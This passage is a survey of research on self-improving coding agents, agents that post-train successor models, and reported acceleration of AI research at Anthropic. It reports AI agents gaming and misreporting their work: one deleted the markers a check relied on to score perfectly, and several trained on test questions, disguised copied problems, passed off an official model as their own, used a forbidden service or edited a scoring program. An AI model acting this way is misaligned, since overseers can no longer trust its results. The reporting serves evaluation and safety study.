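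Here α is the agent's score from 0 to 1 and n is the number of its children that can edit code. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. With nine children, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as a childless agent that solves 20% of the tasks. Weak agents therefore keep a chance of becoming parents. This proved useful in the main experiment, where two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents.

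The language model's weights stay fixed, as does the outer loop that chooses parents, runs the tests and maintains the archive. The instructions to o1 are also fixed, and they include a lot of human advice, such as not to force the agent to use particular tools and to avoid loops that might never end. In the main experiment, o1 was also given the hidden tests for the failed task, so it could in principle have passed on the answers. Zhang, Hu and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes and found no sign of this.

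### What the agents gained

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations, creating one new agent in each. They used two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (real problems from open-source Python projects) and Polyglot (programming exercises in several languages). A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

They also tested three restricted versions. In the first, only the original agent made edits. The second kept no archive, and each edit started from the latest working agent. The third imitated SICA (the Self-Improving Coding Agent), a similar system from 2025, by always choosing the best agent so far as the parent. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how SICA promotes its best-scoring agent to make the next change.

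| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot, 50 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Original agent makes all edits | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive | 23.0 | 14.0 |

When the original agent did all the editing, the SWE-bench score rose from 20% to 39%. Letting self-improved agents do the editing added another 11 points, so about three fifths of the total gain didn't require a better editor. Without the archive there was almost no progress, because one bad edit handicapped all the later ones.

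Human engineers commonly make many of the same changes. The agents learned to view selected lines of a file and to replace a piece of text without rewriting the whole file. They also began to reject solutions that were empty or changed only the test files, to make several attempts, and to use a model to choose the best one. The best agent came close to OpenHands, a human-designed open-source agent that solved 51.0% of the same SWE-bench tasks using the same model.

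However, *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025), a study of agents that design other agents, concludes that the gains rarely justify the cost of designing and running the new agents. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), only 5 of 39 configurations produced agents that beat a human-built baseline on tests of maths, science and programming.

### How much of the score is noise

Testing every agent thoroughly would have cost too much, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested in stages. Each new agent first attempted 10 tasks, to check that it worked at all. Agents that passed attempted another 50. On SWE-bench, agents that solved more than 40% of these 60 tasks and ranked among the top two in the archive attempted 140 more, for a total of 200.

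An agent that can solve 40% of all tasks of a certain kind will typically score about 15 percentage points too high or too low on a random sample of 10 tasks, 6 points on 60 and 3.5 points on 200. Luck can therefore eliminate a good agent early or make a mediocre one look like a breakthrough. The SWE-bench tasks were also less varied than a random sample, because the first 60 came from just two software projects, Django and Sphinx, and the other 140 from Django and Astropy.

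As in a search for merges, choosing the highest-scoring agent inflates its score. On Polyglot, the starting agent scored about the same on the 50 tasks used in the search (14.0%) as on the full benchmark (14.2%), but the best evolved agent scored 38.0% on those tasks and 30.7% on the full benchmark. The drop probably reflects luck, adaptation to the 50 tasks, or both. The 50.0% score on SWE-bench was not checked in this way, and it came from 200 tasks that were also used to select the agent.

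The full method gave fairly consistent results across three Polyglot runs, averaging 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report no repeat runs for the restricted versions, so the exact size of the differences in the table is uncertain.

A single average can also hide changes in how an agent succeeds. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) compares sixteen evolved agents with the agents they started from, running each one eight times on every task in a test of banking support or computer work. It measures both reliability (how consistently an agent succeeds) and coverage (how many tasks it can solve at all). Eight evolved agents improved on both measures, four improved on one and got worse on the other, one became more reliable with no change in coverage, and three got worse on both.

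### Other models, benchmarks and languages

Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested whether the gains carried over to other models by running the starting agent and the best evolved agent with models that had not been used to attempt the tasks during the search.

| Benchmark | Model | Starting agent (%) | Evolved agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
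| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 |

"Darwin Gödel Machine: Open-Ended Evolution of Self-Improving Agents" concludes that the improvements carry over between models. The SWE-bench results support this, but the gains on Polyglot were only about one point. The Polyglot agent had evolved with o3-mini solving the tasks, so its new code may mostly have fixed problems that the Claude models did not have.

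Transfer between benchmarks was also uneven. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent that evolved on Polyglot. But the Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points more than the starting agent. Changing the programming language mattered less, as an agent that evolved only on Python tasks did about as well in other languages as one that had evolved on tasks in those languages.

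### A perfect score without the improvement

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also used the system to reduce fabricated tool results. When its input became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text. In one case, it reported that six software tests had passed when it had not run any.

To detect imitated tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code record a marker whenever it actually used a tool. If the marker appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Agents scored up to 1 for avoiding imitation and up to 2 if they also used tools in every call to the model. Each agent attempted three tasks, and the search ran for 150 iterations.

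One agent reached the maximum score of 2.0 after only two modifications in its line of descent, but it had not solved the problem. It had removed from its records the markers that the check used to detect invented tool calls, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The second-best agent scored 1.67 without tampering with the check. Its ancestors had improved the record-keeping and then tried several remedies, including deleting invented results from the text, which keeps them from the reader but does not stop the model from producing them.

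The first agent could defeat the check because the markers came from code it could edit. The researchers had hidden the scoring functions from the agents, which they found made gaming less common but did not prevent it. The search program would have picked the agent that disabled the check as the winner, and people discovered the problem only by examining what that agent had done.

This is easier with a self-modifying agent than with a merged model, because the agent's changes are lines of code that a person can read, and the archive records which agent made each one. Reading them takes time, and a harmful change may look harmless, so automatic checks can supplement the reading. *The Meta-Agent Challenge*, for example, labels every run as clean or as detected cheating.

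### Selecting by the success of descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine prefers parents with high scores, but a mediocre agent may have better descendants than a strong one. The *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, which Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) describe in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, therefore judges an agent by its whole *clade*, the biological term for an ancestor together with all its descendants:

estimated potential = tasks solved by the clade / tasks attempted by the clade

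Suppose agent A solved 30 of 60 tasks and its descendants solved 60 of 180, while agent B solved 24 of 60 and its descendants solved 96 of 180. The Huxley-Gödel Machine favours B as the next parent because B's clade (B and its descendants) solved 50% of its tasks and A's solved only 37.5%, even though A itself solved more of its tasks than B (50% against 40%).

The system draws a random success rate for each agent from the range that is plausible given its clade's results, then picks the agent with the highest draw. This range is wide for a clade with few results, so the system occasionally picks an agent from it even when another clade has a higher estimated success rate.

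The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates testing agents from creating new ones. It assigns one task at a time and can switch to a more promising agent at any point, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine gives each working child a fixed batch of tasks, even if the child keeps failing. The Huxley-Gödel Machine creates a new agent only when the number of completed tests, raised to the power 0.6, is at least as large as the number of agents, so 800 tests allow for about 55 agents.

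Wang, Piękos and colleagues prove that a search could make the same decisions as the original Gödel machine if it knew the expected final score of the best agent in each clade. The proof assumes that tests are repeatable, that only the final agent matters and that the Gödel machine's proofs use no resources. The real system has only an estimate of this score based on past tests, so the Gödel machine's guarantee does not apply to it.

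In the comparison with earlier systems, every search started from the same agent and could run up to 800 tests.

| | SWE-bench, 60 tasks (%) | Polyglot (%) | Processor hours, SWE-bench | Processor hours, Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0 | 20.3 | – | – |
| SICA | 50.0 | 25.4 | stuck on repeated errors | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3 | 27.1 | 1,231 | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7 | 30.5 | 517 | 347 |

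The Huxley-Gödel Machine beat the Darwin Gödel Machine by two tasks out of about 60 on each benchmark, which could easily be chance. The saving in computing time is more convincing, although part of it comes from running tests and edits in parallel rather than from choosing better parent agents.

A larger search, which used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and ran 8,000 tests, raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4% with the model GPT-5 mini. Wang, Piękos and colleagues then tested the winner on 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used. It solved 40.1% of them, which was eleven more tasks than the starting agent (34.8%) but only one more than SWE-agent (39.6%), a leading human-designed agent using the same model.

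### Making the improvement procedure editable

In both systems, people decide how an agent looks for improvements. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this procedure editable too. A *hyperagent* is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits both the task agent and itself. The meta agent starts with a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code. It can read earlier agents' code and results, and it is given the number of iterations remaining.

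The researchers kept the archive from the Darwin Gödel Machine and ran each method five times. On Polyglot, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, compared with 30.7% for the original system, which people had designed for coding. The two more important tests were outside coding. In one, the agent read a research paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In the other, it wrote a reward function, a formula for scoring a simulated robot's movements during training. The table gives median scores on new tasks. A perfect score for paper review is 1.

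| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Existing human-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The hyperagents' lead over the version that people had adapted to each subject was not statistically significant. The zeros for paper review exaggerate the contrast with the other methods. The starting agent failed at that task because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the format.

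Some of the meta agents built tools for their own work. One wrote code to track scores across generations. Another kept notes, which show that a builder who looks only at accuracy can miss large changes in behaviour. Generation 55 judged 63% of papers correctly and accepted 25%, while generation 64 judged 61% correctly and accepted 53%. By generation 66, an overcorrection had raised the acceptance rate to 94%, and accuracy had fallen to 52%.

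Zhang, Zhao and colleagues did not let their agents change the language model, the tasks, the scoring or, in the main experiments, the choice of parents. This prevents agents from rewriting their own test, but they can still learn tricks that raise the score without improving the work. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), which uses a similar pair of agents to design optimisation algorithms, describes all the project's source files as editable, including the testing procedure. If the agents can change that procedure, any improvement needs to be confirmed on a separate copy of the test.

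### Does a better coder make a better self-improver?

The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on the assumption that an agent which scores higher on coding tasks will also be better at improving itself. This is plausible because editing an agent is a coding task. For example, a tool that replaces one line without overwriting a whole file helps an agent both solve coding tasks and edit its own code.

The experiment in which the original agent made all the edits supports the assumption. Self-improved editors reached scores 10 or 11 points higher on the two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of the agents they created could still edit code, compared with 32.5% of those the original agent created. So evolved agents were, on the whole, better editors than the original agent. But a search also has to choose among the evolved agents, and for that the coding score must distinguish good editors from bad ones.

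Wang, Piękos and colleagues compared each agent's score with the best score any of its descendants later achieved. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot. For SICA, it was 0.44 and 0.27. An agent's own score therefore accounted for less than 20% of the variation in its descendants' success. The clade estimate's correlations were 0.78 and 0.63, calculated without the results most closely related to the descendant being predicted.

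The weak correlations could overstate or understate any link between coding and editing ability. Children inherit most of their parent's code, so a good coder would tend to have high-scoring descendants even if it were no better at editing. This inheritance raises the correlations, making them even weaker evidence for the assumption. On the other hand, random errors in the scores lower the correlations. Early agents lower them further because they tend to have low scores but more time to produce a successful descendant.

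Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested this more directly by separating the two skills. They took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards and gave them a new subject, grading solutions to Olympiad maths problems. A fixed meta agent created new task agents for 50 iterations, and the researchers measured how much better the best one was than the first.

| Parts taken from the evolved hyperagent | Median gain in grading accuracy |
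|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, so skill at a task and skill at improving an agent can be separate. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine, which had become good at the earlier subjects, produced no gain in the new one. The assumption is therefore reasonable for coding, where the two skills overlap, but not for other kinds of work. The size of the gain should be treated with some caution, because the first task agent again scored zero by using the wrong format, and a meta agent that had learned to spot this error would have a large advantage.

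The advantage also did not clearly last. When the meta agents could keep improving themselves for 200 iterations, the experienced hyperagents reached 0.640 and those starting from scratch reached 0.610, but the difference was not statistically significant. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. The transfer test compares only an inexperienced meta agent with an experienced one. Researchers could test for acceleration by taking meta agents from successive stages of one run, giving each the same task agent and budget, and checking whether the gains keep growing from stage to stage.

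## Agents that train successor models

Besides rewriting their own code, agents can change the weights of a successor model by taking over its post-training. *Post-training* is the training after pretraining that teaches a model to follow instructions, reason and refuse some requests.

Discussions of agents that train successor models often conflate three abilities: carrying out a known training recipe without help, finding a better recipe than existing ones, and producing a successor that is better than the agent itself at training models. Only the third would let the gains compound. Most of the experiments published in 2026 test whether agents can carry out a recipe.

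### Ten hours and one processor

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, March 2026) tests agents on post-training. The agent gets a base model with roughly 2 to 4 billion weights, a target benchmark, internet access, one H100 data-centre graphics processor (GPU) and ten hours. It gets no starter code, training data or suggested settings. It may choose any data and training method, but it must not train on the test questions, alter the scoring program or submit a different model.

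In one run, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Google's Gemma-3-4B on the programming benchmark HumanEval. It first tested the base model, which solved none of 20 problems. It then found a public set of programming examples and wrote a filter to remove any that contained HumanEval function names. The first training run, on about 203,000 examples, hit a time limit after nearly six hours, 38% of the way through. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, completed a run, and added a missing configuration file that the new model needed to load. After one more round of training, the model solved 37.3% of 150 problems. The agent's own model calls cost $4.62.

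Rank and colleagues paired four base models with seven benchmarks. The best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, against 51.1% for the official versions that the models' developers had post-trained. The average gives more weight to benchmarks on which official post-training brings smaller gains.

| Benchmark | Base model | Base model, better prompt | Opus 4.6 agent | Official version |
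|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

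The "better prompt" column gives the base models' scores without any training, when the prompt contains a few worked examples and leaves out the chat format. The agent's lead over this column comes entirely from function calling, where the model must write a correctly formatted request to a piece of software. On the other six benchmarks taken together, the untrained models did slightly better. Much of what the agents achieved was therefore teaching the base models the expected answer format, which Rank and colleagues also regard as the easy part of the task.

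Agents sometimes train a model to outperform its developer's official version on a narrow task. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a function-calling benchmark, compared with 67% for Google's own version. But Google trained its version for many purposes, while the agent trained for that one benchmark and had no reason to preserve the model's other abilities.

All the agents relied mainly on *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Only the agents based on Claude also used reinforcement learning, with a method called GRPO. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely.

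### Training on the test

Some agents broke the rules. Rank and colleagues had a language model inspect each run's code and data, and in the later part of the study it flagged 23 cases, involving five agents, in which training data contained or closely followed the test. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times so that the model it was training would memorise them. Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training data and added "_custom" to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. Kimi K2.5 read the scoring criteria for the health benchmark and wrote training examples to match them.

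Kimi K2.5 also submitted the official version of Qwen3-1.7B as its own work after its training attempts had failed. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in one run that it must not use OpenAI's paid service to generate training data, then used it for that purpose about four and a half hours later. Rank and colleagues think the instruction was probably no longer in the text the model could see. In an earlier version of the experiment, an agent edited the scoring program to raise its result.

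Flagged runs received the base model's score, so the published averages exclude the cheating that the inspection caught. But the inspection can miss cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which produced the 89% result on function calling, also trained three of the four base models on that benchmark's test questions, because the public dataset labels those questions "train".

Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding such shortcuts, since Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags (12 in 84 runs). But Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score (21.6%) and no flags. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* that some of six preliminary runs with the newer Claude Fable 5 involved test contamination or changes to the official scoring interface. They used Opus 4.6 for their main experiments partly for this reason.

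Someone who receives only the finished model and its score cannot tell whether the model has memorised the answers or learned the skill. To find out, they need the training data and code, or new questions that the agent could not have seen.

### Better execution, same strategy

*AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, June 2026) gives agents more structure by dividing the work into planning, data preparation, training, evaluation and record-keeping, with rules for each. For example, the agent must read the benchmark's scoring code before it formats any data, do a small trial before a full training run, and inspect 15 randomly chosen answers after each evaluation. The average score on PostTrainBench rose from 23.2 to 26.9 with GPT-5.4, and from 12.1 to 19.6 with the weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

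Yu, Yin and colleagues also removed parts of the system in tests with Qwen3-4B. The full system scored 32.6, and an agent without it scored 26.7. Removing only the training rules lowered the score to 20.2, below that of the agent without the system, so the remaining parts may depend on the rules. In Rank and colleagues' tests, repeated runs of one agent typically differed by about two points, which makes the smaller differences uncertain. The rules came from people experienced in training models, so the gain does not show that agents can work out such rules themselves.

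Lim and colleagues analysed 1,338 attempts at PostTrainBench to find what agents still lack. They distinguish execution changes, such as fixing a bug or adjusting the learning rate, from strategy changes, such as switching from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning or using a different source of data. They conclude that agents execute training reliably, but this applies mainly to attempts that got as far as training, because the researchers could verify a training run in only 900 of the 1,338.

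The agents changed strategy in only 74 (2.1%) of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training runs. Their initial choice of strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, usually started by fine-tuning all the weights, whereas OpenAI's Codex usually trained an adapter.

To find out why, Lim and colleagues gave an agent based on Opus 4.6 a journal of past experiments, a library of practical advice, and a second agent that examined each trained model and suggested improvements. With this help, the main agent closed 75% of the gap between the base model and the official version, compared with 49% without it. In the three runs they studied closely, the main agent followed all 22 suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy. On HumanEval, the second agent recommended reinforcement learning in 11 of 14 reviews. The main agent wrote the code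 for it but never ran it, and trained 14 versions with supervised fine-tuning instead.

The researchers then restarted three completed runs from their midpoints and told the agent to switch to a specific method. Its final score was 65.2% on GSM8K, compared with 47.8% when it had continued on its own, and 62.8% on HumanEval, compared with 52.0%. When they only asked the agent to reconsider its strategy, without naming an alternative, it kept the old one and did no better.

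Lim and colleagues conclude that agents do not decide to abandon a strategy when it stops working. The experiment only partly supports this, because the researchers chose when to switch and which method to switch to after seeing how the original runs ended, so the agent also benefited from their hindsight. However, the agent had already read the recommendation to use reinforcement learning on HumanEval and could carry it out when told to, so a lack of information or skill does not explain its behaviour there.

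### Athanor: four agents and one model

In PostTrainBench, agents train a model to specialize in one benchmark. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) instead had agents train a single model to do well at six kinds of task. Four copies of Claude Opus 5.5, each with eight GPUs, worked as a team for 104 hours. They started from Alibaba's base model Qwen3-4B-Base and were told to raise its average score as far as possible.

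The agents could see their results on a *development suite* of six benchmarks, including every answer the model gave. A second suite, which the agents did not know existed, tested the same six abilities with different questions. The scoring program ran where the agents could not access it. They could use 447 public datasets but could not call or download another model to act as a teacher. The researchers had searched the datasets for overlaps with both suites.

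The agents chose the data, training methods and settings themselves, but people had built the setup they worked in. The starter code covered supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and merging with MergeKit. Running it unchanged raised the development score from 16 to 36. Zhou, Wang and colleagues had also used earlier campaigns to find and remove practical obstacles. Compared with PostTrainBench, the team had a newer model, this starter code and more than 300 times as much GPU time, so better agents are only one possible reason for the better result.

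All four agents began with supervised fine-tuning on much the same data. One collection of worked solutions, written by a stronger model, supplied 76% to 87% of the public examples in each agent's first mixture. The final model's best ancestor from this stage scored 49.7.

One agent then examined the answers that had hit the length limit and found that in most of those on programming and logic, the model had got stuck repeating the same text. Five of the six benchmarks were evaluated with *greedy decoding*, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Reinforcement learning normally trains a model on randomly sampled answers, which rarely get stuck in this way, so it did not correct the fault. The agent changed the training program to use greedy decoding for about a quarter of the training answers. Together with a new set of problems, this raised its model's score to 57.3.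 The other three agents adopted the change within hours, and one of them reached 61.7.

For the first 15.8 hours, the agents read one another's files but shared no models. Then the researchers sent a message telling them that only the team's best model would count, a rule missing from their instructions. An agent fetched a teammate's model for the first time 56 seconds later, and by the end the agents had fetched teammates' models 57 times.

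### What merging contributed

From hour 21 onward, every new best model was either a merge of different agents' models or a model trained from such a merge. The table shows the best development score among the final model's ancestors at each stage.

| Stage | Best score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.7 |
| Merging across agents | 65.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the merged models' own best answers | 66.1 |

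The increase from 61.7 to 65.5 roughly measures what merging added. Zhou, Wang and colleagues did not repeat the campaign without merging, so some of these 3.8 points might have come from further training alone. In individual experiments, averaging two equally good models from different agents gained two to three points.

These conditions favoured merging, much like those for a model soup, because the models shared a base and had trained for the same six tasks on similar data. The agents could also test each merge on the full development suite.

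The agents also moved merged models further from the base by multiplying the task vector by 1.2 or 1.3. This improved logic and reduced knowledge, while the average score rose by less than a point, which may be noise. In the last stage, the agents had a merged model answer each training problem four times, kept the shortest correct answer, and fine-tuned the model on those answers. The final model is an average of models from two agents.

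Progress slowed as the merged models became more closely related, much as it did in the evolving populations described earlier. At hour 36, one agent noticed that all the team's models relied on the same data and started a new line from other sources. The new line scored about 55 when the team's best was near 62, and merging it into the main line made that line worse at logic, so the agent dropped it. The team reached 60 within a day and gained only about seven more points in the remaining three days. The campaign cost about $11,800, with roughly $8,000 spent on the last six points.

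### Level on average, behind on logic and maths

After the campaign, Zhou, Wang and colleagues tested the team's model and the official one, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, again with a longer answer limit.

| Ability | Development: team | Development: official | Hidden suite: team | Hidden suite: official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 38.4 | 44.2 | 33.3 | 42.5 |
| Logic | 63.0 | 79.5 | 62.5 | 77.7 |
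| Programming | 51.1 | 45.1 | 37.9 | 33.6 |
| Knowledge | 70.4 | 64.1 | 43.3 | 36.5 |
| Following instructions | 85.2 | 84.1 | 37.6 | 30.3 |
| Multi-step action | 95.6 | 81.8 | 74.7 | 66.8 |
| Average | 67.3 | 66.5 | 48.2 | 47.9 |

The averages are too close to say which model is better. The team's model was clearly behind in mathematics and logic, but its score on the multi-step action benchmark offset this. That benchmark consists of household tasks in a text-based simulation, and the agents had trained on examples from it. Without that benchmark, the official model leads by 1.8 points on the development suite and 1.2 on the hidden one.

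The result also depends on which models the team's model is compared with. It writes out its reasoning before it answers, so Alibaba's reasoning models of the same size are a natural comparison too. The better of these scored 80.5 on the development suite and 63.0 on the hidden one, far ahead of the team's model. However, Alibaba says it trained its small Qwen3 models on the output of its larger ones. The agents could not do this directly, but they did so indirectly by using public data that stronger models had written.

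The hidden suite makes it unlikely that the team's gains came from memorising the development questions. However, it closely resembles the development suite, since its logic puzzles are the other half of the same collection and its household tasks come from the same simulation. Neither suite tests whether the model refuses harmful requests. Post-training normally teaches models to do this too, but the agents' only goal was to raise the development score, so equal averages are not evidence that the two models are equally safe.

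The agents checked the format, length and difficulty of their training examples but rarely whether the answers were correct. One agent noticed that some supposedly correct answers looked wrong and planned a filter for them, but never ran it. After the campaign, the researchers searched for questions from the hidden suite in the 108 datasets in the final model's lineage. They found none in the 61 datasets they could scan completely. Another 30 had been lost with the computers' local disks, and 17 were too large to scan completely, though all of these derived from material that the researchers had already filtered or that the agents had generated.

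The team's recipe used mostly known methods. Using greedy decoding for practice answers was a real improvement that an agent devised from its own measurements, but it was a small change aimed partly at how the evaluation worked. Zhou, Wang and colleagues ran only one campaign and did not test the recipe on other base models.

### How much of its own research Claude does

At the largest AI companies, agents work alongside researchers on models far bigger than these. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

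In a March survey of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that they produced four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

The value of faster coding depends on how much of the job is coding. If coding took half of a researcher's time and became eight times faster, and nothing else changed, the old workload would take 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 56% of the time, making the researcher about 1.8 times as fast. People can also change how they work to make more use of code that is quick to write. Kwa (2026), of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried several economic models of this, and in all of them the researcher became more than twice as productive. This assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Kwa presents this as a personal opinion that others at METR disagree with.

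Anthropic also describes tests of research skill. In one, Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. In another test, agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and recovered 97% of the performance lost through weak supervision. Two human researchers had recovered 23% in a week. But people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

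Choosing what to work on remains harder for Claude. Anthropic collected 129 cases in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and had another copy of Claude judge whether its proposed next step was better than the researcher's. The judge rated Mythos Preview's step better 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model five months earlier. Anthropic notes that this doesn't fairly compare people with models, because the researcher had chosen badly in every case.

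### METR's estimate of the speed-up

METR, an outside organization, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 examining the company's progress, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

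The main measurement is an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. The scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave factors between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the factor was 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

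METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, Anthropic would be working about 1.2 times as fast as before even without AI assistance. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the speedup on less well-defined work could be quite different.

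Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where the removals affected them.

The exact speed-up factor matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's public risk report in August put the factor below two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and said it was plausible that the factor had already exceeded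 two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

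### Is this recursive self-improvement?

Anthropic defines *recursive self-improvement* as an AI system fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor, and says this has not happened yet. *RSI Is the New AGI* describes how the phrase spread on social media after Anthropic published its figures on code. But those figures reflect people working faster with a better tool. Engineers have long used computers to design faster ones, and few would call a computer self-improving for that reason.

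Anthropic answers that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude already does this work well. Even if people keep choosing the direction, each of them can direct much more work. This is a good argument that research will speed up, but it does not show that research could continue without people. Lim and colleagues' agents kept refining a method that had stopped working, which is a reason to doubt that it could for long. Anthropic replies that judgement may be one more skill that models acquire late.

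The experiments and the companies' figures each lack a different part of the loop. In Athanor, agents did nearly all the research, but their successor is a small model far less capable than Opus 5.5, and nobody asked it to train anything. At Anthropic, the successors do get better at the work that produces the next model. Scores on PostTrainBench also rose within about half a year, from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 17.1% for Opus 4.5 and 23.2% for Opus 4.6. But people, computing power and earlier versions of Claude all contributed to these models, and METR's figure of 80% is only a guess at the share due to AI.

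Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation of METR's results puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Cotra makes a similar extrapolation, provided that the acceleration compounds. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but a single doubling of speed is not evidence of compounding. Under compounding, each new model speeds up work on the next and the pace keeps rising, whereas a one-time doubling would leave research at a steady double pace. As with the hyperagents, distinguishing the two requires measurements from several successive stages, and a speedup range of 1.3 to 3 for the first stage is consistent with both.

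## What merging does to safety and unintended behaviour

The agents in Athanor merged models many times, but nobody asked them to check whether the merged models still refused harmful requests. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) show why that check matters. They merged general chat models, which usually refused harmful requests, with specialist models that often answered them. They gave every model 1,733 unsafe prompts and used another model, Llama Guard 2, to label each answer safe or unsafe.

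The table shows the percentage of safe answers for three sets of parent models and for merges made with TIES. Hammoud and colleagues chose the merge settings in three ways: a grid search, an evolutionary search that scored only the specialist skills, and the same evolutionary search with safety added to the score.

| Parents (safe answers, %) | Grid | Search, skills only | Search, skills and safety |
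|---|---|---|---|
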